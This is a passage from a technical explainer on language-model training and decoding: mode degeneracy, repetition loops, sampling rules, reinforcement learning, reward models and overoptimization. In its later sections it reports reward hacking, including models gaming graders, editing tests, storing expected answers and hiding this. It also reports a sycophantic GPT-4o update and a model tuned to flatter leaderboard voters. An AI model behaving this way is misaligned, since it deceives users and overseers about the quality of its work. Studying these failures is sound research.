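How much self-delusion matters in practice depends on how quickly the model's observations reveal what the demonstrator knew. If a driving model has as good a view of the road as the recorded driver had, it has little to be deluded about. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many such tasks. Their evidence is mathematics and very small examples, so it does not show how often self-delusion causes failures in large systems.

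#### When the hidden information is the writer's skill

A later paper identifies a related problem called predictor-policy incoherence, in which the hidden variable is the model's implicit prediction of what kind of agent produced the actions. The paper's abstract is on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Suppose half the authors in a set of calculations make errors at 1 per cent of steps, and the other half are careless and make errors at 20 per cent. A model that predicts these calculations perfectly assigns a probability of 10.5 per cent to an error at the first step. After one error, it assigns a 95 per cent probability to the author being careless, and the probability of an error at the next step rises to 19 per cent. When the model continues its own output, it samples each step from these predictions, so an error it makes by chance leads it to imitate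 a careless author.

This might partly explain self-conditioning. It fits the finding that larger models were no less affected, since a better predictor should more readily recognise a careless author. It also fits the suggestion that reinforcement learning removes the effect by rewarding right answers. But Sinha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a simpler mechanism, copying earlier answers, could produce the same results.

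The model in this example still imitates its data perfectly, because in both, half the calculations resemble those of careful authors and half resemble those of careless ones. A designer who wants correct calculations therefore needs the remedies for unsuitable data, such as filtering or labelling it.

### Checking what the demonstrator knew

A designer can test for drift by having the model continue a true history and one it generated, both of the same length, and comparing the results. If the model does much better with the true history, the designer can correct only the errors in the generated one to see whether they caused the difference. The comparison should include histories as long as those in real use, since a test on 60 words is weak evidence of how an agent will perform over a day's work.

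This test can miss self-delusion. The designer should list everything the people in the recordings could see, remember or look up, and mark what the model will not have. For example, a customer-service agent writes "I have checked your account, and we sent the refund on Tuesday" after looking at the account. A model trained only on the messages learns to write the sentence without checking. Its loss on recorded messages may still be very low, because the agents in the recordings had always checked.

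The designer can add the missing information to the input, both in training and in use. If that is impossible, demonstrators can work with only what the model will see, so that the recordings also show them asking questions and admitting uncertainty. This usually makes the demonstrations slower and less impressive. For the customer-service model, a program can require an account lookup before the model writes about a refund and put the result in the context, so that the refund date comes from the account rather than a guess.

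## Why the most probable output is often a bad one

For long outputs such as stories and melodies, a model's most probable sequence, called the mode, can look nothing like the data. This matters because even a perfect model needs a decoding rule, and the obvious one is to choose the mode.

There are too many possible sequences to compare, so designers usually approximate the mode. The simplest way is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, but it can miss the mode. Suppose a text begins with A (probability 0.6) and continues with one of ten equally likely words, or begins with B (probability 0.4) and always continues with the same word. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.06, although the text that begins with B has a probability of 0.4. Beam search makes fewer such errors because it keeps several partial texts, extends each by every possible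 token, and keeps the few most probable results.

### A hundred tosses of a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so nobody will ever see it. Each sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, at 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, but there are 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, so together they have a probability of 8 per cent. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97 per cent of the time.

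Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average log loss is close to the entropy of the source. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.673 nats per toss, and a sequence of 100 tosses with 60 heads has exactly this average loss. The all-heads sequence has an average loss of only 0.511. An output can therefore be unlike the data because its loss is too low.

### One meaning with many wordings

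Language poses a further difficulty because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which means "I will begin" or "I will start". If translators use both equally often, a perfect model gives each a probability of 0.5, so a low probability does not imply a bad translation.

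Ten independent choices between two options produce 1,024 wordings. Suppose these are equally likely and share 99 per cent of the probability, while an empty output has the remaining 1 per cent. Each good wording then has a probability of just under 0.001, so the empty output is about ten times as probable as any of them. Similarly, a bland reply with only one usual wording can be more probable than each of a thousand informative replies.

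Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, showed how often this happened in machine translation. They found the exact mode with a search that abandons any partial translation already less probable than a complete one it has found. The search can't miss the mode this way, because adding a word can only lower a translation's probability. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

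| Search method | Missed the mode | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Beam search gave good translations only because it so often failed to find the most probable one. For nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. Even with a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable for 25.8 per cent of sentences.

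Dividing each translation's log probability by its length removes the advantage of short outputs. With this change, exact search scored 36.4 on the roughly half of the sentences that the researchers could process this way, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They considered the change a workaround that did not fix the fault in the model.

### Is the model, the rule or the data at fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, since an empty translation is never right. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blamed the decoding rule of seeking the mode, also called MAP decoding. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, then randomly sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence from them. Depending on the language pair, 3 to 33 per cent of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and usually only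 one. The samples also matched human translations more closely in length than beam search output did, and usually in word choice too.

For the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences, the 1,000 samples together covered less than 1 per cent of the probability on average. When probability is spread so thinly, the choice of most probable translation is close to arbitrary. This is only a partial defence of the model, because a single random translation scored worse on average than the beam search output in every language pair, even though the samples matched the data's overall statistics.

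*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) attributes bad modes, or most probable outputs, to the training data. Suppose some share of training examples contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs, such as an empty line, instead of a good one. If a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, a bad output becomes the mode only when that share exceeds one third. If a scientific paper has 2^100 equally likely good abstracts, a share of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. Even a perfect model would have a bad mode in these cases, because it would match the data.

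Their experiments fit this explanation. The most probable output of the language model LLaMA-7B was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions, and most of the exceptions were factual questions with a single answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on complete responses, the figures were only 16 and 7.7 per cent. In a translation model, good outputs ranked just below a small number of bad ones. A search for the most probable output of a given length, up to 12 tokens, nearly always found fluent text if the length allowed a full sentence.

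The three explanations are compatible. Noise in the training data can give a perfect model a bad mode, but Yoshida and colleagues do not suggest that real models are perfect. If a model gives an empty output a probability of 1 per cent, that may be a modelling error or an accurate reproduction of the noise. Either way, if the empty output is the mode, a rule that seeks the mode will produce it every time, whereas sampling would produce it about once in a hundred outputs.

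### How repetition feeds itself

In longer texts, the usual failure is repetition. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 passages of web text by up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66 per cent of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. So did 28.94 per cent with beam search that kept 16 partial texts at each step, and 0.28 per cent of the human texts. The model assigned the greedy text a perplexity of 1.50 and the human text 12.38.

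Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is never the most predictable text because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but the coin example shows that typical sequences can differ from the most probable one even without such a tendency.

Repetition also makes further repetition more probable. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, repeated a sentence up to 100 times in a model's input and measured the probability the model gave to each of the sentence's tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability in over 90 per cent of cases, even when the "sentence" was a string of random words. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. It rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences greedy decoding writes. Only 0.02 per cent of sentences in the encyclopedia articles the model was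 trained on repeat the one before.

Part of the mechanism also helps models follow examples in their prompts. Attention heads known as induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes research in which these heads dominate the others and certain neurons amplify the copying.

Copying is probably only part of the explanation. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) gave small models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82 per cent led to loops under greedy decoding. It then put the same repeated phrases in the prompt to make the models copy them. The model examined most closely was unsure at first when copying from the prompt, but confident from the start when the loop arose by itself. It also relied on partly different attention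 heads in the two cases.

### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned in models that write long reasoning before they answer. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from the AIME, a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, the rate was 76 per cent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37 per cent for one with 32 billion, both trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses, and more often on hard problems (51 per cent) than on easy ones (13 per cent). The larger model whose reasoning it was trained on looped in 4 per cent.

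A student that learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues propose two errors in learning that could cause the extra looping.

The first case arises when moving forward is hard to learn and going back is easy. Suppose the training text moves forward with probability 0.7 and returns to an earlier point with probability 0.3. If the model cannot tell which of five ways forward is right, it minimises its log loss by giving each a probability of 0.14. Greedy decoding then always goes back, because that option has probability 0.3. A small Transformer showed this behaviour after training on walks through Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs that sometimes returned to the start. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5 per cent of the time, less often than if it had picked one of the five arms at random.

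The second cause is that a model's errors persist. In another version of the task, the training walks tried arms at random until they found the goal, so the model should have given each arm a probability of 0.2. Instead it slightly favoured some arms, usually the same ones each time it returned to the centre. Greedy decoding always took the most probable arm, so this small preference became a loop, and it reached the goal in 44 per cent of cases, compared with about 99 per cent for sampling. The model's second choice also tended to stay the same, although greedy decoding never took it, so the model was not merely copying its past choices. When the training walks slightly favoured untried arms, greedy decoding succeeded every time.

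In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems likely to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. The looping rate reached 62 per cent for one open model with 7 billion parameters, but was 4.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning switched on. On AIME problems, no model exceeded 10 per cent. Loops of digits occurred in all kinds of model, while loops of whole statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. Statement loops often began when a model was stuck and kept starting new attempts with words such as "But" and "Wait". In these loops, the model's ideas started to repeat before its wording did.

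Duan and colleagues found no clear link between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less. The findings may differ because the two groups compared different models. In Duan and colleagues' results, the looping rate fell from 62 to 50 per cent between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but stayed near 30 per cent across three sizes of Qwen3. The problem persists in newer small models. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning was longest and most repetitive on the tasks where it performed worst.

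### What each choice trades away

#### Plain sampling

Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. It rarely gets stuck repeating itself, and if the model matches the data, so do the outputs. This means it also reproduces faults scattered through the data. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of 100-word stories in which each word is misspelt with probability 0.1. A sampled story has only a 0.003 per cent chance of containing no misspellings, while the most probable story contains none.

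Real models also give slightly too much probability to thousands of unsuitable tokens, an error that log loss penalizes only lightly. Even a small chance of drawing one of these tokens at each step adds up over a long text. Holtzman and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, whose samples were less predictable than human text.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
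| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| 40 most probable tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.36% |

#### Temperature

Temperature makes the probabilities more or less extreme before sampling. At temperature $T$, token $i$ gets the probability

$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At 0.5, the coin's probability of heads rises from 0.6 to 0.69. Lowering the temperature makes unsuitable tokens rarer, but it also makes good but less common ones rarer and loops more frequent.

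Raising the temperature breaks many loops but doesn't correct the probabilities that cause them. In a version of the star-graph task where going forward was hard to learn, Pipis and colleagues' model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would have taken 25. Duan and colleagues still found loops of digits at that temperature.

#### Truncated sampling

Truncated sampling removes the least probable tokens and rescales the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. If that number is 40, it keeps 39 doubtful tokens when one token has a probability of 97 per cent, and excludes 60 good ones when 100 good tokens share the probability equally. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. At 95 per cent, it keeps one token in the first case and 95 in the second. Nucleus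 sampling came closest to human text in their combined measure of quality and variety, with a score of 0.97, though top-k sampling with 640 tokens scored 0.94.

Truncation, which discards tokens whose predicted probability is below a threshold, can prevent a model from sampling impossible tokens. If a model never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001, any token to which it gives more than 0.001 must have a true probability above zero. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023), Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues prove that truncation can guarantee this for every token sampled. However, it also prevents the model from writing some rare but valid continuations.

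Truncation can also make a loop permanent by turning a nearly certain token into a certain one, as *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) points out. Suppose each token of a repeated 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.97. Plain sampling has a 46 per cent chance of departing from the sentence on each pass. Nucleus sampling at 95 per cent keeps only the repeated token at every step, so it never leaves the loop.

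#### The candidate most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding draws several samples and picks the one most similar to all of them on average. With samples $y_1, \dots, y_S$ and a similarity measure $u$, it chooses the candidate $h$ with the highest value of

$\frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$

Suppose a model produces the four translations below, and we measure the similarity of two translations as the number of words they share divided by the length of the longer one. Each translation has a similarity of 1 to itself.

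| Sample | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the train is late | 0.63 |
| the train is delayed | 0.56 |
| the train runs late | 0.56 |
| (empty) | 0.25 |

The three wordings overlap with each other, so the empty output loses even if it is the most probable of the four. Eikema and Aziz tried this method with 30 samples and METEOR, another measure of overlap between translations. On the test sentences, the method scored higher than beam search for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3) but lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). They used METEOR both to choose and to grade the translations, which probably favoured their method.

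The method requires 30 generations and about 900 comparisons per sentence. It removes isolated errors but also discards unusual good outputs, so it suits translation better than fiction. If most samples share a mistake, the selected output will contain it too. Designers can instead use a learned score to select among samples.

#### Unlikelihood training

Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed changing the training instead. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) gives the loss at each step as

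$-\ln p(y_t) - \alpha \sum_{c \in C} \ln(1 - p(c))$

where $y_t$ is the true next token, $C$ contains the earlier tokens other than $y_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This discourages loops under any decoding rule, but the loss is no longer proper. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be a name already mentioned or a new word. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives the name a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Xu and colleagues, who studied repeated sentences, object that names and set phrases have to recur. They train the model on artificially repeated sentences and penalize only that kind of repetition, which reduced loops without raising perplexity.

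Sampling needs no further training, so Nguyen (2021) argues in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* that it would be the better choice if both approaches worked equally well. But sampling doesn't remove the model's tendency to repeat itself, and *Straight to the Gradient* found that it gave poor results on tasks where the input largely determines the output.

#### When greedy decoding is right

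Greedy decoding suits tasks with one short correct answer. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and these match how often each is right. Always choosing the first gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, while sampling gives it only 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of the time. Eikema and Aziz note that choosing the most probable output is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, where similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It is therefore the right rule when only an exact match counts.

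A problem with one correct answer can still require long reasoning, which can be worded well in many ways and may loop under greedy decoding. The designer can sample several reasoning chains and take the most common final answer. This applies the exact-match rule only to the final answer, so chains with different wording can count toward the same answer.

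## Replacing the loss with a score for whole outputs

Decoding rules work with whatever probabilities training has produced. The designer can instead change those probabilities by training the model on its own complete outputs. The model writes a summary, a melody or a program, a procedure scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

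*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) argued that training on a score for whole outputs fixes two faults of next-word training. The model learns from words it generates itself, as it must when in use, and the score applies to the whole text instead of one word at a time. Scheduled sampling addresses only the first fault, because it still compares each word with the reference text.

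The new score is still a proxy, and its optimum is more sensitive to errors than that of log loss. Log loss is lowest when the model matches the data, so the data constrain every probability. A model maximizes the expected score, by contrast, by always producing the top-scoring output for each input. If the score wrongly ranks one output in a billion above all the others, the optimal model always produces that output.

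### Learning from a single number

The basic method, REINFORCE, draws an output $y$ from the model and compares its reward $r(y)$ with a baseline $b$, the reward expected at that point. Where log loss pushes up the recorded word, REINFORCE pushes the word that the model drew. If that word has probability $p$, the strength of the push is

$(r(y) - b)(1 - p)$

If the baseline is 0.3, training on a summary with a reward of 0.5 makes all its words more probable, including the clumsy ones, and training on one with a reward of 0.1 makes all its words less probable. Training therefore needs many samples to separate the good word choices from the bad.

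This does not work when the model starts from random weights. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word headlines, and almost all are gibberish. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE alone to learn their tasks. Their method, MIXER, first trains on log loss. It then uses the reward to train only the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extends this to earlier words until it reaches the beginning.

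### Overlap with a human text

Ranzato and colleagues used two measures of overlap as rewards. ROUGE-2 is the share of word pairs in the human text that also appear in the model's text. BLEU is based on the shares of the model's phrases that appear in the human text, with a penalty for brevity. With either reward, the best output is the text with the highest expected overlap with what a person would write. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the same criterion to choose among samples.

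MIXER raised the score on all three tasks tested, from 13.0 to 16.2 for headlines, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for image captions. The gains depended on which measure was used as the reward. On headlines, the BLEU score was 9.32 after training on BLEU but 5.80 after training on ROUGE, which was lower than the 8.16 from ordinary training.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, checked whether a higher score meant a better text. They trained a news summarisation model in three different ways, and five people rated each of 100 summaries from each version on a scale of 1 to 10.

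| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. They often ended in fragments, such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Fragments can raise the score by adding words that match the reference summary, because ROUGE does not measure whether the words form a sentence. Adding log loss to the reward restored readability and kept about half of the gain in ROUGE, but summaries could still be inaccurate. One summary from the model trained with both described the racing driver Jenson Button as a team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain", which the article does not say.

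### A second network as the judge

Adversarial training replaces the fixed measure with a network that estimates the probability that an output is real, and uses that probability as the reward. SeqGAN combines this idea with policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists SeqGAN among methods for generating sequences.

If the judge sees equal numbers of real and generated outputs, its best estimate that $y$ is real is

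$\frac{p_{data}(y)}{p_{data}(y) + p_{model}(y)}$

When the model matches the data, even the best judge can only guess, giving every output a one-half probability of being real. The ideal result is therefore the same as with log loss, a model that reproduces the data, including its faults. The advantage is that nobody has to define realism, and the judge can detect new faults as the model changes.

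The usual failure is a loss of variety, called mode collapse. If the data is half "aa" and half "bb", as before, and the model always writes "aa", the ideal judge gives "aa" a probability of 1/3 of being real data and "bb" a probability of 1. Writing "bb" would earn a much higher reward, but the model never writes it and so never receives that reward. Log loss penalizes the omission, because every "bb" in the data produces an infinite loss.

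### Rules from a music textbook

Rules work well when the designer can say what is wrong with the outputs. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a network that predicted 92 per cent of steps correctly in unseen melodies. Yet 63 per cent of the notes it generated were in excessively repeated runs, because it used the familiar shortcut of copying the last step. The researchers wrote rewards, based on a composition textbook, for staying in key, resolving leaps and repeating motifs, and deducted 100 points for each excessive repetition. They also penalised the network for moving away from the original model.

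In the most successful versions, excessive repetition almost disappeared and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 to about 75 per cent. Listeners preferred the new melodies. Rules with small rewards had less effect. A melody earned only 3 points for having a single highest note, and the share of melodies with one fell from 65 per cent to between 56 and 59 per cent.

When the score consists only of rules, any melody that obeys them is optimal, however little it resembles music. The researchers trained a network on the rules alone, and the original model assigned that network's notes an average log probability of −3.65, about what it would assign to notes picked at random from the 38 available symbols.

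The same team tried to generate drug-like molecules, written as strings of letters. The network learned to score well by writing "N", a single nitrogen atom, or a long chain of carbon atoms. The researchers added penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for runs of carbon longer than any in that data. The final network produced more valid molecules (36 per cent instead of 30), but a standard measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. That measure was part of the reward, but simple molecules scored well on the other parts.

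### Predicted approval

Most people can recognise a helpful answer more easily than they can write rules for one. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a network, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The best answer under this objective is the one with the highest predicted approval. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* (Pitis, 2023) sorts the failures into three kinds: the reward model may have the wrong form, the preferences may be ambiguous, or the reward model may generalise badly to new outputs.

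A reward that accurately predicts approval can also be the wrong target. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that validated almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training language models with human feedback, summarises OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the main rewards. The new version had done well on standard tests, and users in trials had preferred it.

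The same month, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The ranked version was an experimental one, tuned for these voters, that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model placed far lower when it was added later.

### Automatic checks

For code and mathematics, a program can check the result. Politeness and length don't affect the score, and repeating the check takes little compute. Any output that passes gets the top score, so if a sorting function has to pass three tests, a program that stores the three expected answers scores as high as one that sorts.

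Lambert writes that current models trained at scale on such rewards exploit graders, test software and tools instead of solving the task. The philosopher Sven Neth cites 2025 work by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which language models gamed the scoring of coding and other problems and hid that they had done so. Adding hidden tests makes stored answers less useful, but it doesn't help if the model can edit the test files or read the expected results.

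A model also learns nothing from checks until it passes one. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts contains no success 99 per cent of the time. This kind of training therefore works only if the model already has good coverage after next-step training.

### The penalty for leaving the original model

Jaques and colleagues' penalty is now a standard part of training on rewards. Let $p_0$ be the original model and $q$ the new one. Training maximises

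$E_q[r(y)] - \beta\, KL(q, p_0)$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is a reverse KL with the original model in place of the data, so it tolerates lost variety better than unfamiliar outputs.

The optimum has a simple form:

$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. Substituting $q^*$ into the objective turns it into

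$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, KL(q, q^*)$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is at its best, zero, only when $q = q^*$.

According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists knew this form long before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an application of Bayes' rule, where the original model is the prior belief and the exponential of the reward is the evidence.

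#### How a rare mistake takes over

Suppose a model writes an ordinary summary 90 per cent of the time and an excellent one 10 per cent. Once in 100,000 attempts, it writes one word over and over. The reward is 0 for an ordinary summary and 1 for an excellent one, but a faulty reward model scores the repeated word 3. The table shows the optimum for different penalty weights.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Excellent | Repeated word | Mean reward | KL from original |
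|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.001% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 45.0% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 22.9% | 71.4% | 5.6% | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 30.6% | 67.5% | 2.33 | 7.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.00 | 11.51 |

As the penalty weakens, the mean reward keeps rising even after the share of excellent summaries peaks at about 72 per cent and collapses, so choosing by reward alone would select the last row.

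With a correct reward, a weight of 0.2 would have given 94 per cent excellent summaries. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives the exact shortfall caused by using a faulty reward. On the penalised objective with the true reward, the model scores $\beta\, KL(q_{faulty}, q_{true})$ below the best possible value, where $q_{faulty}$ and $q_{true}$ are the optima for the faulty and the true reward. Here the shortfall is 1.80, more than the value of an excellent summary.

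The penalty protects mainly against the reward model's errors on rare outputs. Moving all probability to an output the original model writes once in 100,000 attempts incurs a penalty of ln 100,000 = 11.5 nats. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer that the original model already gives a fifth of the time, moving all probability to that answer incurs a penalty of only ln 5 = 1.6 nats.

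### Measuring the turn from better to worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the true scores. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

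The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small reward model went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best-of-N: $d\,(a - b\,d)$

reinforcement learning: $d\,(a - b \ln d)$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

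Larger reward models raised the peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation and reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

#### Why the true score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the reward equals the true value plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Among outputs whose reward is $x$ above average, the true value is above average by

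$x \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true value}}{\text{variance of true value} + \text{variance of noise}}$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in reward is a real improvement in the output, so a higher reward never means a worse output.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping. The repeated word in the table is an error of this kind, since errors that followed a bell curve would almost never include one so large on such a poor output.

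These experiments used models that are now old, and took their true scores from another network. They leave out any gap between what people choose in a comparison and what they really want. But the pattern has held in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

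### When an incomplete score must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when the fall is unavoidable. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the four start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a total value of 18. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system raises the proxy, it might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which has the best possible total, 20. But the proxy is highest at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1.

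Their first theorem is that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

This need not be a disaster, so the second theorem gives conditions under which the outcome becomes as bad as one likes:

- For any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable.
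- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

#### The objection to compactness

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but considers the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss when the attributes missing from the proxy have a floor. Suppose value is $x + y$, neither can be negative, and resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising $x$ alone gives $x = 4.25$ (approximately) and $y = 0$. Compactness holds wherever someone starts, but starting with 3 of each leads to a loss of value, while starting with 2 of each leads to a small gain.

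It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. Proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The first theorem then implies that full optimisation ends below the starting point. The recommendation example meets this condition because the total started at 18 and cannot exceed 17.3 when community well-being is 0. The compactness theorem does not guarantee a loss in this example, since well-being cannot fall below 0.

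Neth's condition is easier to check and seems closer to what designers fear. A summary limited to 100 words has the same structure, since words that increase overlap with the reference take up space that could have been used to make the text readable. But both results describe where unlimited optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. Real training stops early or penalises moving away from the starting model, so whether it reaches the harmful region depends on how strongly it optimises the score.

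### How hard each method pushes

Next-step training exploits flaws in its loss the least, because the loss is computed only on recorded text and training cannot search for other texts that the loss overrates. The same is true of multi-token prediction, which takes its targets from the same recordings.

Best-of-N selection does search, but only among the N outputs it samples, so it can multiply an output's probability by at most N. In the summary example, the best of 100 samples is an excellent summary 99.9 per cent of the time and the repeated word 0.1 per cent of the time. With 100,000 samples, the repeated word wins 63 per cent of the time. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the faulty reward is 3 or 3 million.

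Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update starts from the already changed model, so an output that was once too rare to matter can become common and earn further reward. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the closed-form optimum puts all probability on the output with the highest reward, however unlikely that output was under the original model.

This does not make best-of-N better in general. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score, although it had to move much further from the original model. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be unsafe for another. Best-of-N also has to generate N outputs for every answer, while a model trained by reinforcement learning generates only one.

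### Keeping the score useful

#### An anchor in the recordings

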